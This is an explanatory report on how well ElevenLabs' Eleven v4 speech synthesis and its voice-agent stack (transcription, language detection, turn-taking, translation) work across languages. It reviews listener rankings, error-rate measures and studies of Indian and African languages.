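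On 26 October ElevenLabs added a setting, clone_strength, that controls how closely a professional clone follows its training samples. It runs from 0 to 1, and the company recommends 0 for most uses, which is surprising advice for someone who has just recorded half an hour of speech to get a closer copy. The reason may be that a looser copy can respond faster or sound more expressive. At launch, ElevenLabs let customers run a professional clone as an instant one for either purpose, and clone_strength now controls that choice in its dialogue API.

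Keeping the setting low may also reduce the speaker's accent when her voice is used in a second language. The samples contain her accent as well as her voice, so following them more closely probably reproduces more of the accent. A Spanish company whose spokeswoman recorded only in Spanish could start at 0 for calls in Polish and have a native Polish speaker listen before raising the setting.

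## How good is the speech in languages with little training data?

In its valuation announcement, ElevenLabs wrote that its models speak, listen and translate "at a human level" in over 90 languages, which together have more than 5.5 billion native speakers. The public evidence for v4 is much narrower. v4's first place in an independent ranking is probably based on English speech alone, and nobody appears to have published a language-by-language test of v4 by early December 2026.

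Tests of older ElevenLabs models and of rival systems suggest that v4 should be competitive in the larger Indian languages, but its quality in African languages remains very uncertain.

### How listeners judge synthetic speech

In a blind preference test, listeners hear two recordings of the same text and choose one without knowing which system made each. Testers can use the Bradley-Terry statistical model to turn thousands of these choices into a score for each system. The difference between two scores predicts how often listeners will prefer one system to the other. On the Elo scale, a system that leads by d points should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 24 points therefore means winning only about 53% of the time, while a lead of 72 points means about 60% and a lead of 191 points about 75%.

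A ranking like this compares systems with each other, so it can't show whether speech is better in one language than in another. If every system spoke Lao badly, one would still come first in Lao, and its score could match that of an excellent system in French.

Whether listeners can declare a tie also matters. Artificial Analysis makes its listeners pick a winner every time. VoiceArena's *TTS Benchmark · June 2026* (2026) allowed ties, and 39.8% of its 44,387 comparisons ended in one. Without that option, many of those listeners would presumably have chosen almost at random. VoiceArena tested nine models in English, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese, Portuguese and Vietnamese before v4 came out. Its listeners also flagged 67,263 defects, about three for every four clips, and VoiceArena concluded that reliability is now a bigger problem than naturalness.

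Listeners can also rate each clip on its own, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average, called a mean opinion score (MOS), can show that even the best system is poor, and testers can ask about several qualities separately. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) reports ratings of multilingual speech from several openly available TTS models. The average was only 3.0 for naturalness but 4.1 for how much of the content listeners understood. In the 15 languages spoken by one of the models, XTTS, the averages were 3.3 and 4.2. Its task was easier because the researchers used other models for lower-resource languages that it didn't cover. A caller might understand such a voice without much trouble but still find it unpleasantly artificial.

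Opinion scores are hard to compare between studies, as *TTSDS2*, a paper on measuring speech quality, notes. Listeners might give a clip a 4 when they hear it alongside mediocre speech, but a 3 alongside excellent speech. Comparing languages is even harder because each language needs its own listeners, and some groups may rate more strictly than others.

### What software can measure

Hiring native listeners for 90 languages is expensive, so developers also use automatic scores. The most common is word error rate (WER). A speech-to-text system transcribes the synthetic speech, and the tester compares the transcript with the original text. WER is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of words replaced, D the number dropped, I the number added, and N the number of words in the original.

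Suppose a TTS model has to say, "Your new card will arrive on Tuesday before ten o'clock," and the transcript reads, "Your new car will arrive Tuesday before ten o'clock." One word is wrong and one is missing, so the word error rate (WER) is 2/10, or 20%. The WER doesn't show which system caused the errors. The TTS model may have dropped the "d" in "card", or it may have said the word correctly and the transcription system transcribed it wrong.

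Transcribers make more mistakes in lower-resource languages, which have less training data for speech-to-text as well. The tester therefore has to run the same transcriber on people reading the same sentences. The following numbers are invented to show the calculation:

| Invented example | Spanish | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| WER on human recordings | 3% | 20% |
| WER on synthetic speech | 5% | 26% |
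| Difference | 2 points | 6 points |

The raw scores for synthetic speech differ by 21 points between the languages, but most of that gap came from the transcriber. Subtracting its errors on human speech leaves the Hausa voice only 4 points worse.

Subtraction gives only an estimate. In the Hausa example, the transcriber gets a fifth of the words wrong even when a person reads them, so a TTS mistake on one of those words may not raise the count. If TTS mistakes are spread evenly, the 6 extra points came from the other 80% of words, and the true TTS error rate is closer to 7.5%. The difference can also be negative, because a clean synthetic voice may be easier to transcribe than a person in a noisy room.

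A transcriber can also hide errors in the speech. *Habibi* (2026), a study of speech synthesis in Arabic dialects, warns that a multilingual transcriber may "correct" speech that lacks features of the intended dialect. A transcriber that specializes in one dialect avoids this but often handles noise and unfamiliar material less well, so the study used both kinds. Similarly, if a Yoruba transcriber writes without tone marks, a voice could get the pitch of a word wrong and still receive a perfect score.

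For cloned voices, developers often report speaker similarity. A neural network converts the original and synthetic recordings into two lists of numbers, and the score measures how closely the lists match, usually as the cosine of the angle between them, with 1 for a perfect match. This score is poorly suited to testing v4's promised native accents because the lists can capture accent as well as voice. If a man from Ohio clones his voice and has it speak Spanish, a clone with his American accent could score higher than one with a native Madrid accent.

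None of these scores can replace listeners. *TTSDS2* compared 16 automatic measures with more than 11,000 human ratings. Only the paper's own measure had a rank correlation above 0.50 with the ratings in every type of speech tested. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure and the listeners put the systems in the same order. An independent test of the paper's measure would be useful.

Developers can also train a model to score well on these measures. The French company Mistral did this with its own TTS model, using a late stage of training to improve WER and speaker similarity (*Voxtral TTS*, 2026). That may well make the speech better, but it makes high scores on those two measures less convincing as evidence of overall quality.

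### What v4's first place covers

Staniszewski and Dabkowski say Artificial Analysis ranked v4 first. Artificial Analysis ranks models by blind votes in two arenas. In the Provider Voice Arena, each model speaks with up to eight of its maker's voices, all with US or UK accents. In the Controlled Voice Arena, every model clones the same recorded voices, so a model can't win just because its maker chose a more appealing voice.

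Only the Controlled arena covers languages other than English, namely Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Mandarin Chinese, Portuguese, Spanish and Vietnamese. Each of these languages has one male and one female reference voice, both from native speakers, and raters must speak it as their first language. Artificial Analysis ranks the models separately in each language and publishes each ranking once the models have enough votes.

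v4's first place was probably in the Provider arena. 华尔街见闻's *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*, an undated item from a Chinese financial news site, puts Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS, from the Chinese company Alibaba, first in the Controlled arena with a score of 1177. Version 3.0 was still near the top of the Provider arena on 8 September, so the news about 3.1 probably dates from around v4's launch or later. If v4 did lead the Provider arena, native English speakers in the United States and United Kingdom put it there by listening to English.

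Such a result is limited because English listeners can't judge a Spanish rolled "r", the tones of Hausa or the vowels that Hebrew leaves unwritten. They also can't tell whether a voice recorded in one language sounds native in another. A high rank in the Controlled arena would be more useful to a company with callers in Hanoi or Cairo, but all ten of that arena's languages were already on the Flash v2.5 list, so it covers none of the languages that ElevenLabs added with v3 or v4.

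A model can also lead by a small margin and only briefly. On 3 June, Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026) put an Alibaba model first with a score of 1219, plus or minus 16, but the top five models were within 24 points. Two undated snapshots of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* and a reading that Gradium (2026) took from the Provider arena show how often the leader changed before v4. The number of models in each snapshot suggests their order.

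| Reading | Models ranked | Leader | ElevenLabs' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | 71 | Inworld Realtime TTS 1.5 Max (1208) | Eleven v3 third (1176) |
| Later snapshot | 84 | Alibaba Fun-Realtime-TTS (1224) | None in the top five |
| 8 September 2026 | 92 | Cartesia Sonic 3.6 (1282) | v3 Conversational eighth (1210) |

In the later version of the *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, only two points separate Alibaba's model from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. Gradium notes that scores drift by a few points a day. For example, v3 Conversational has 1210 points in the September reading but 1220 in Artificial Analysis' *v3 Conversational Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis*.

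v4's current rank is unconfirmed. ElevenLabs last updated its launch post on 19 October and its valuation announcement on 5 November. The launch post still calls v4 first, and the announcement says that both v4 models lead "independent benchmarks", although it links only to Artificial Analysis. Since Artificial Analysis recalculates its scores several times a day, a customer should look up the live ranking, preferably the one for the language its callers speak.

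A larger independent test wouldn't necessarily show how good the speech is in languages with little training data. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) collected 785,679 human ratings of 31 TTS setups, including Eleven Multilingual v2 and Eleven v3, through a platform run by Hume, which also makes voice models. But the main tests were in English, with native speakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Only one of the seven groups of tests was multilingual, and it covered code-switching, the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence.

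### The company's own preference test

Staniszewski and Dabkowski also report that about 75% of listeners preferred v4 to competing models in blind tests. In their chart, v4 gets between 65% and 81% of the votes, depending on the competing model. They don't break down the results by language, so the results can't show whether v4 wins by as much in Swahili as in English.

The margins are surprisingly large. On the Elo scale, a 65% preference rate corresponds to a lead of 108 points, and 81% to a lead of 252. But the top three models in Artificial Analysis's 8 September ranking were within 41 points of one another, so listeners should have preferred the first to the third only about 56% of the time. If ElevenLabs tested v4 against models as good as those, either v4 is far ahead of them or the test was quite different from Artificial Analysis's arena.

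The type of text may explain some of the difference. The chart's image file has "Expressiveness-chart" in its name, which suggests that listeners heard emotional or dramatic lines. v4 specializes in these, and they probably produce larger differences between the models than a sentence about a delivery date would. Its advantage could therefore be smaller in customer service, even in English.

Mistral's results show how much the test setup can affect a comparison between the same two models. Native speakers compared Mistral's Voxtral TTS, which supports nine languages, with ElevenLabs' older Flash v2.5. They preferred Voxtral in 58.3% of comparisons when each model used its standard voices, and in 68.4% when both models cloned a voice from a short recording.

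Mistral, which makes a rival product, chose to compare Voxtral with an ElevenLabs model built for speed. It also reports that Voxtral beat Eleven v3 on speaker similarity, an automatic score. But in the later Artificial Analysis snapshot, Voxtral had 1081 points, 143 behind the leader. A model can therefore have a high win rate in its developer's own test and a modest place in a wider ranking. None of Mistral's results are for v4.

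### The best evidence from Indian languages

The most useful study for judging ElevenLabs outside English is *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven TTS systems in the Indian languages Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. Native-language experts checked the 5,357 test sentences, which covered subjects typical of real services. More than 1,900 native speakers made over 120,000 comparisons between pairs of anonymous clips. For each pair, they first chose the better clip, or called both good or both bad, and then judged details such as pronunciation and noise.

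| System | Score | Win rate | Languages supported, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS | 1129 | 70% | 10 |
| Eleven v3 | 1056 | 57% | 9 |
| Sonic 3 | 1051 | 56% | 8 |
| Bulbul v3 Beta | 1022 | 52% | 9 |
| Speech 2.8 HD | 994 | 47% | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini TTS | 943 | 40% | 5 |
| IndicF5 | 806 | 19% | 10 |

Eleven v3 shared second place with Sonic 3, since the difference between them was too small to be reliable. Google's Gemini came first in nine of the ten languages. In Marathi, v3 was nearly level with it. In the other languages, v3, Sonic 3 and Bulbul changed places, but the differences were fairly small, so v3 doesn't seem to have collapsed in any of the nine languages it supported. (It doesn't support Odia.)

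This is good evidence that a general model can do well in languages other than the very largest. v3 scored higher overall than Bulbul, which specializes in Indian languages, and far higher than IndicF5, an open model for the same market. IndicF5 is one of only two systems that support all ten languages, but it lost about four-fifths of its comparisons, so a list of supported languages reveals little about quality. The result is more credible because several of the researchers work at AI4Bharat, which released IndicF5, and they ranked their own organization's model last.

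v3's lead over Bulbul depended on the text. When all numbers, formulas and acronyms were already written out as words, v3 led by 47 points. With the raw symbols left in, Bulbul had 1048 points and v3 had 1044, which is a tie given the margins of error. Scores are relative, so this doesn't prove that v3 misread more symbols, but it fits with the problems that ElevenLabs' older models had with numbers. A bank's agent, which has to read out balances and dates all day, would have had less reason to prefer v3 than its overall score suggests.

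The raters judged v3's speech to be clear and faithful to the text, but less expressive and lively than Gemini's. Expressiveness and intelligibility were the strongest predictors of which clip they preferred. Anand and colleagues gave the systems no style instructions, so v3couldn't benefit from its emotion tags. They also used each system's recommended default voice. If v3's default voices weren't native to the language being tested, a native voice might have done better.

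Listeners in different languages seem to want similar qualities in speech. The researchers trained a model on some of the languages to predict which clip listeners preferred from their detailed judgments, then tested it on Bengali, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi and Urdu. It chose the preferred clip 86.1% of the time, with accuracy between 83.6% and 91.0% in each language. ElevenLabs advertises v4 as more expressive, which would probably please listeners in all of these languages if it is true in each of them, but the study can't show whether it is.

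The results may also be less reliable for older callers, since 94% of the raters were 40 or younger. The ranking only compares v3 with other systems within each language, so it doesn't show whether v3's Kannada is as good as its Hindi.

### African and other lower-resource languages

The evidence from Africa is less favorable to large shared models, and none of it includes ElevenLabs. *OpenBibleTTS* (Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of Bible recordings in 37 languages and language varieties, of which 19 are African, 13 are South Asian and two are Southeast Asian (Vietnamese and Hiligaynon, a language of the Philippines). ElevenLabs lists 19 of the 37 for v3, including Chichewa, Hausa, Lingala and Swahili.

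Each language has 64 to 128 hours of recordings with matching text. The researchers used them to train three kinds of TTS model for each language, then compared these with two much broader systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS and OmniVoice. OmniVoice covers more than 600 languages and was trained on 581,000 hours of speech.

No system was best in every language. Listeners gave Gemini the highest ratings in most of the languages they judged. But single-language models built with EveryVoice, an open toolkit, produced the most intelligible speech, and listeners preferred them in several African languages. Models trained on about a hundred hours of good recordings in one language sometimes did better than Gemini, Google's far larger model. One score isn't enough to compare systems, because in many languages the system that was easiest to understand wasn't the one listeners liked best.

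However, when the researchers also tested sentences from Wikipedia and everyday conversation, the small open models trained from scratch did much worse than they had on text from the Bible. A model trained only on scripture would therefore be a poor choice for a voice agent, which has to talk about things like parcels and passwords, even if it reads scripture very well. A model that has learned from many languages and subjects should have an advantage with everyday topics like these.

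*The Thiomi Dataset* (2026) reports scores for small speech models of the same design, each trained on one of ten African languages. Five native speakers of each language rated 50 synthetic clips for naturalness and intelligibility on a five-point scale, and the mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of the two.

| Language | Intelligibility | Naturalness | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 4.03 | 4.21 | 4.12 |
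| Kikuyu | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Kamba | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.84 |
| Somali | 3.70 | 3.82 | 3.76 |
| Luo | 3.67 | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Kimeru | 3.66 | 3.72 | 3.69 |
| Wolof | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.65 |
| Fulani | 3.55 | 3.61 | 3.58 |
| Maasai | 3.37 | 3.45 | 3.41 |
| Kipsigis | 3.34 | 3.42 | 3.38 |

Only Swahili scored above 4.0, the level the researchers consider natural-sounding. Maasai and Kipsigis scored below 3.5, where the researchers see significant room for improvement. With five listeners per language, a small gap such as the one between Kikuyu and Kamba means very little. The 0.74 gap between Swahili and Kipsigis is more meaningful, though stricter Kipsigis listeners could account for part of it.

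Intelligibility scored lower than naturalness in all ten languages. In *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners*, by contrast, listeners understood much more than one would expect from the naturalness scores. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and questions. But a company judging only by naturalness could easily choose a pleasant voice that its callers struggle to understand.

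Of these ten languages, only Swahili and Somali are on the v3 list. The scores can't predict how v4 would do in those two, because v4 is presumably a far larger model and shares what it learns between languages. But the scores show that one design can give quite different results in languages spoken in the same country, such as Swahili and Kipsigis in Kenya.

For Pashto, which has tens of millions of speakers in Afghanistan and Pakistan, a more basic question is whether the system can speak the language at all. ElevenLabs lists it for v3, but *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) counts ElevenLabs, Google and OpenAI only as candidates until a dated test confirms that their systems can speak Pashto. Its researchers verified only two commercial Pashto voices, both from Microsoft. They don't say that v3 fails in Pashto, only that a listing needs checking. The paper also notes that only a handful of commercial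 providers go beyond the top 20 to 30 languages.

MMS-TTS, an open system from Meta, covers more than 1,100 languages but leaves out Pashto, which is widely spoken.

### Does a shared model narrow the gap between languages?

Gemini's results in India and in most of the languages judged for *OpenBibleTTS* show that one broad system can often beat models built for a particular language or region. The results for v3 in nine Indian languages also suggest this.

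But a shared model can improve every language and still leave a wide gap between them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model raises Spanish from 4.2 to 4.6 and Lingala from 2.8 to 3.4. The gap shrinks from 1.4 points to 1.2, but the Lingala voice may still be too poor for a call about a medical appointment.

Guzmán and colleagues are less hopeful, describing "a persistent gap between broad multilingual coverage and reliable synthesis quality". Their results support this view in several African languages, where listeners preferred a model trained on their language alone. But Gemini came first in most languages, which supports the more optimistic view for those languages. How much a shared model helps seems to depend on the language, and probably on how much the model can use what it learned from related ones.

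A direct test would have native listeners rate one model in many languages, using the same kinds of sentences and mixing in unlabeled human recordings. As in the WER example, the human recordings would show how strict each group of listeners is. If the model was rated almost as highly as a human speaker in Madrid but far lower than one in Kinshasa, its quality would vary widely across the languages it supports.

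Eleven v4 should be at least as good as v3 in most of the languages they share, since ElevenLabs built a new model and advertises better delivery across languages. That would make it a strong option for Hindi, Marathi or Tamil. But its more than 90 languages are unlikely to all sound equally good, and customers can't tell from the list which ones sound worse.

### Which languages the evidence covers

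Outsiders' tests of ElevenLabs models have focused on a small share of the supported languages. The table counts only tests by human listeners, and "other systems" means systems from other developers.

| Languages | ElevenLabs model tested | Other systems tested |
|---|---|---|
| English | v4 and older models | Yes |
| Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Urdu | v3 | Yes |
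| Arabic dialects | v3 alpha, an early version | Yes |
| Somali, Swahili | None | Yes |
| Icelandic, Kazakh, Khmer, Thai, Welsh | None | None |

For Arabic, *Habibi* had 10 to 20 paid native speakers rate each of 21 combinations of dialect and quality. A language list with a single entry for "Arabic" calls for this kind of test. ElevenLabs limits how many custom voices a customer can upload each month, so the researchers used only one voice per dialect. The result for a dialect may therefore partly reflect how well v3 copied that speaker.

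The last row gives only examples. Many of the smaller European languages, most Central Asian languages and nearly all Southeast Asian languages belong there too. Vietnamese is the main exception in Southeast Asia, since both VoiceArena and Artificial Analysis include it. New rankings may not help much. For example, Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026), which appeared two days after v4's launch, is multilingual but focuses on open-source models, and v4 isn't open source.

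The gaps look smaller if one counts speakers instead of languages. The ten languages in Artificial Analysis's Controlled arena make up only about a tenth of ElevenLabs's list, but they have roughly three billion native speakers, more than half of the 5.5 billion that ElevenLabs claims to reach. v4 could therefore sound excellent to most of the people it serves and still be mediocre in dozens of languages. An average weighted by speakers would hardly show the difference, but a company opening a phone line in a language such as Lingala would notice it immediately.

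## What else must work in the caller's language for a voice agent to work?

A voice agent has to understand a language as well as speak it. Suppose a woman in Nairobi calls an online shop and says, "Order yangu haijafika" ("My order hasn't arrived"). Every word except "order" is Swahili. The agent has to detect her language, transcribe the sentence, judge whether she has finished talking, look up the order, write a reply in Swahili and speak it.

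An agent can use only the languages that all of its components support, so v4's total of more than 90 is an upper limit. Language support can differ even among one company's products. *Supported languages formats and limits*, a developer page from the translation company DeepL, tells developers to check support for transcription and translated speech separately. With ElevenLabs' models, an agent is more likely to have trouble understanding the caller than speaking the caller's language.

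### Detecting and switching languages

A company that uses ElevenAgents first chooses which languages its agent will offer. Each additional language has a preset, which can include its own greeting, voice and TTS model. ElevenLabs' July 2026 guide, *Language*, says that a language model translates the greeting automatically and advises customers to check the translation's accuracy and formality. With a separate TTS model for each preset, a shop could use the cheaper Flash v2.5 for Spanish and v4 Turbo for Swahili. In late November, ElevenLabs' *Swift SDK v4* release notes listed a fix that makes an agent keep these choices when a customer publishes it, so anyone who set them up earlier should check them.

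To let an agent switch languages, the company has to add a language detection tool, which the language model calls when the caller speaks a different language or asks to switch. According to ElevenLabs' *Language detection*, the agent can switch only to a language that the company has configured. If the shop had set up only English and French, its agent couldn't switch to Swahili, even if the agent's voice could speak Swahili.

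Detection can also go wrong, since a caller who just says "No" could be speaking English, Spanish or Italian. ElevenLabs warns that background speech or an unusual accent can occasionally cause an unwanted switch. A company can reduce the risk by requiring the first switch to happen within the caller's first two turns. If the agent switches then, it can switch again later to correct a mistake. Otherwise it keeps the same language for the whole call, so a caller who starts in careful English can't change to Swahili when the conversation gets complicated. This restriction is off by default, and ElevenLabs recommends enabling all languages where possible.

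Language detection can also confuse related languages. In October, ElevenLabs fixed a fault in professional voice cloning that rejected Cantonese recordings when language detection labeled them as Chinese. In late November, it improved the language labels in live transcripts of Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

Before v4, ElevenLabs gave very different totals for the languages its agents could use. The May 2026 help page *Which languages can I use with ElevenAgents?* says agents can use any language that v3 Conversational, Flash v2.5 or Turbo v2.5 supports. The marketing page *Global by default and human at every turn* claims "72+". But in the July guide, choosing "All" sets up only 31 languages, probably Flash v2.5's 32 minus English, the default. Since late October, new agent templates in ElevenLabs' command-line tool have used v4 Turbo by default, but a company should still check that it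 can select the language it needs.

### Transcribing the caller

On 9 November 2026, ElevenLabs released two speech-to-text models: Scribe v3 for recordings and Scribe v3 Live for live audio, which voice agents need to transcribe. ElevenLabs reports that Scribe v3 makes 27% fewer word errors than Scribe v2 on FLEURS, a benchmark in which native speakers of 102 languages read translated sentences aloud.

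This relative gain doesn't show the word error rate (WER) in any one language. If every language improved by 27%, a WER of 4% would fall to 2.9%, while a WER of 40% would fall to 29.2%, or nearly three errors for every ten words. Some languages may also have improved a lot and others not at all.

Scribe v3 Live's semantic WER is 44% lower than Scribe v2 Realtime's across 73 languages. Semantic WER generally ignores differences that don't affect the meaning, such as "OK" versus "okay". The 44% and 27% figures use different measures and sets of languages, and compare against different older models, so they don't show that the live model improved more.

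Live transcription is usually less accurate, because the model has to choose words before the rest of the sentence arrives. A company should therefore judge an agent by the live model's results. It should also check which model its developers chose, since ElevenLabs still recommended Scribe v2 in its Python package description of 24 November.

The first Scribe supported 99 languages, although the FLEURS chart in ElevenLabs' *Meet Scribe* covered 102. ElevenLabs' current documentation, *Transcription*, lists 100 languages for Scribe v3 and doesn't list the live model's languages separately. Neither 102 nor 73 is the number of languages Scribe supports.

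The documentation also groups languages by accuracy, but only for Scribe v2. The table below compares these groups with the 74 languages that Eleven v3 speaks, because v4's list is unconfirmed. The table's error rates come from the bands that ElevenLabs used for the first Scribe in 2025, which the current groups probably follow. ElevenLabs' *Speech to Text* gives 5% or less for the most accurate band, and Dataconomy's *Het nieuwe speech to text model van ElevenLabs claimt 97 nauwkeurigheid* (2025) gives 5–10% for the next band and 25–50% for the least accurate.

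| Probable WER with Scribe v2 | Languages | Also spoken by Eleven v3 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 36 | 36 | Kannada, Polish, Vietnamese |
| 5–10% | 21 | 18 | Hindi, Mandarin, Swahili |
| 10–20% | 18 | 12 | Arabic, Hausa, Korean |
| 25–50% | 19 | 5 | Irish, Somali, Urdu |
| No group given | 7 | 3 | Cebuano, Chichewa, Lingala |

The table has 101 languages because it includes Yoruba, which appears in the accuracy groups but not in the documentation's list of supported languages. A Nigerian company would have to ask whether Yoruba is supported.

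Scribe's list includes all 74 languages that Eleven v3 speaks, so an agent can at least try to transcribe them. Scribe v2 probably gets no more than 5% of words wrong in nearly half of those languages, but it may get 25% to 50% wrong in Somali or Urdu. If Scribe v3 cut those errors by 27%, it would still get about 18% to 37% of the words wrong.

The languages new in v4 are likely to be harder to transcribe. Outside the v3 list, only nine languages in the table have a probable WER of 20% or less. v4 adds at least 17 languages, so even if Scribe covers all of them, at least eight must be in the least accurate group or have no published group. An agent using v4 could therefore speak some of the new languages clearly but often misunderstand callers.

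These groups are only a rough guide. A June copy of ElevenLabs' *Transcription* has almost the same groups and applies them to both Scribe v1 and v2, so they don't show the effect of newer models. Hindi was in the top group in 2025 but is now in the second. Urdu is in the lowest group, even though everyday spoken Urdu is very close to Hindi. Differences in script and spelling may explain part of that gap, because WER depends on how words are written as well as how well the model recognized the sounds.

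### Phone lines, accents and mixed languages

FLEURS consists of recordings of people reading prepared sentences, while callers hesitate, correct themselves and talk over traffic noise. Traditional phone lines also remove sound above about 3,400 Hz, which carries much of the difference between "s" and "f". Scribe v3 will probably make more errors on a company's phone line than on the benchmark, but its release notes don't include a figure for the difference.

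Since 2 November, ElevenLabs has let enterprise customers configure an agent through the API to ask a caller to move somewhere quieter when other people are talking nearby. They have to supply a translation of this message for each additional language, or a Swahili caller in a noisy room might hear the request in English.

Recognition errors on regional speech are harder to fix. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* describes how differences between Modern Standard Arabic and regional dialects make speech recognition difficult for current systems. Scribe has only one entry for Arabic, in the 10–20% group, which doesn't show whether a caller from Casablanca would fare worse than one from Riyadh. A native Moroccan voice won't help if the agent mistakes "I don't want to cancel" for "I want to cancel".

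Callers also mix languages. The woman in Nairobi used an English word in a Swahili sentence, and a caller in Delhi might ask, "Mera order kab deliver hoga?" ("When will my order be delivered?"). A transcriber set to only Hindi could turn the English words into similar-sounding Hindi ones. Scribe v3 Live's multilingual mode can keep each language in its own script, as in "मेरा order कब deliver होगा?" For recordings, customers can instead specify the expected languages in Scribe v3.

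Mixed speech is also difficult to score. Indian writers often spell "order" in Hindi script, as "ऑर्डर". If the correct text uses that spelling and the transcript has "order", ordinary WER counts an error even though the model recognized the word. A semantic measure should accept both spellings. ElevenLabs listed Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, among its agents' languages before v4, but the Scribe v3 release notes give no separate score for mixed speech.

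Names are another common source of errors, but customers have more control over these. For live transcription, a company can supply up to 50 key terms, such as its product names. Scribe v3 Live can also consult a library of up to 10,000 terms when the audio seems to match one. A courier in Nairobi could use the library for neighborhood names such as Kilimani and Kileleshwa. This could prevent some of the most serious mistakes, though it doesn't fix weak recognition of ordinary Swahili.

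### Judging when the caller has finished

The agent also has to decide when to reply. The simplest method is to wait for a set length of silence. If the wait is short, the agent interrupts callers who pause to think, but if it is long, every reply feels slow. French callers usually read out a phone number in five pairs of digits, so an agent with a short wait could easily interrupt after the second pair.

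Scribe v3 Live offers turn prediction, which uses the context of the conversation to estimate whether the caller has finished speaking. ElevenLabs gives the example of someone who pauses halfway through a phone number. ElevenAgents uses the same turn detection.

The cues that a caller has finished speaking vary by language. A Japanese caller might say "Kaiyaku shitai n desu kedo", which literally means "I'd like to cancel, but" and is a complete, polite request. A model trained mainly on English might wait for the rest of the sentence, leaving both sides silent. ElevenLabs' release notes don't include turn prediction results by language, so a company should test turn prediction with native speakers who talk as they would on a real call.

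### Answering the question

The language model then has to work out what the caller wants. On 2 November, ElevenLabs made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default language model for new agents, and later that month it added GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and two Gemini 4 models. The release notes cover the models' reasoning levels and service tiers, but not their accuracy by language.

Language models learn mostly from text, and there is far more text in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. Models tend to make more mistakes in languages with less text, although stronger models have narrowed that gap. A frontier model can probably handle a simple question about a parcel in Swahili. But companies often choose smaller models for phone calls because callers don't like to wait, and these may be weaker in such languages. ElevenLabs runs both GPT-6.2 models at low reasoning effort unless the company using them changes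 the setting. That suits a quick conversation, but the company should check that the agent is still accurate in its callers' languages.

Replies can also take longer to generate and cost more in languages that need more tokens than English, and a fast TTS model can't fully offset the delay.

An agent can also make mistakes when it uses tools, even if it replies fluently in the caller's language. In a sample refund tool from ElevenLabs, the possible reasons are "damaged", "late" and "other". If a Polish caller says that her parcel arrived "uszkodzona", the language model has to select "damaged". It may also have to search an English help document to answer a Polish question, or match a name transcribed in Cyrillic to a customer record in Latin letters.

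The TTS model then reads out whatever it receives. If the language model gets the refund policy wrong, v4 will speak the mistake as fluently and expressively as a correct answer, and a better voice could make the mistake more convincing.

### How the errors add up

An invented example shows how small differences can add up. Each figure is the chance that a component handles one exchange correctly, given that the earlier components did.

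| Invented example | Transcription | Language model | TTS | Whole exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-resource language | 95% | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Lower-resource language | 80% | 90% | 95% | 68% |

The last column is the product of the others: 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.91 and 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68. The success rates for the whole exchange differ by 23 points, although the TTS success rates differ by only four.

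In the same example, raising TTS in the second language from 95% to 99% would lift the whole exchange from 68% to 71%, while raising transcription from 80% to 90% would lift it to 77%. A company whose agent often misunderstands callers would therefore gain more from better transcription than from switching to v4.

Most calls involve several exchanges. If each exchange had the same independent chance of success, about 63% of five-exchange calls in the first language would contain no failure, compared with 15% in the second. Real calls should go better, because a good agent can ask the caller to repeat something, and a language model can often infer a wrongly transcribed word from context. But asking again takes time, and callers may give up after the third attempt.

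The calculation also leaves out language detection and turn-taking. If either worked only 95% of the time, the results would be lower still.

### Eleven Realtime and Realtime Translation

A company can let ElevenLabs choose the components by using Eleven Realtime, which has been available to every ElevenAgents customer since 2 November. ElevenLabs handles the speech-to-text, language model and TTS settings, and the company supplies the voice, instructions and tools. The default version, v1 Mini, is the fastest and cheapest. The other, v1 Max, reasons before it answers and suits agents with complicated instructions.

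The release notes don't list the languages that Eleven Realtime covers. Because ElevenLabs manages the components, a customer presumably can't replace just the transcriber if Swahili callers have trouble with it. A company that has trouble with one language might do better to use an ordinary agent for that language and choose each model itself.

Realtime Translation, which ElevenLabs released to enterprise customers on 19 October, lets two people talk when they don't share a language. It detects the speaker's language, or the customer can set it. It starts producing translated speech while the person is still talking, and it also provides live transcripts in both languages. The shop could use it to connect its Swahili caller to an employee who speaks only English.

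Realtime Translation uses v4 Turbo by default, so it can speak only the languages v4 supports. The release notes don't list its source or target languages. For a two-way conversation, the system has to transcribe and speak both languages and translate each into the other. Customers can switch to Eleven v3 or Flash v2.5, but Flash would limit the output to 32 languages.

Customers can also choose how soon the translation starts. Starting early reduces the delay, but word order can make it risky. Korean sentences normally end with the verb, so a translator working into English has to wait for it or guess. On 2 November, ElevenLabs reported that it had improved Korean word order and fixed a fault that caused the system to repeat or skip clauses in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Because these fixes came two weeks after the release, it is worth testing each pair of languages separately.

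### What ElevenLabs announced in New York

Three of the announcements at ElevenLabs' New York summit on 11 November could affect multilingual agents, but none was a finished product customers could use that day. *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes them but does not specify which languages they will cover.

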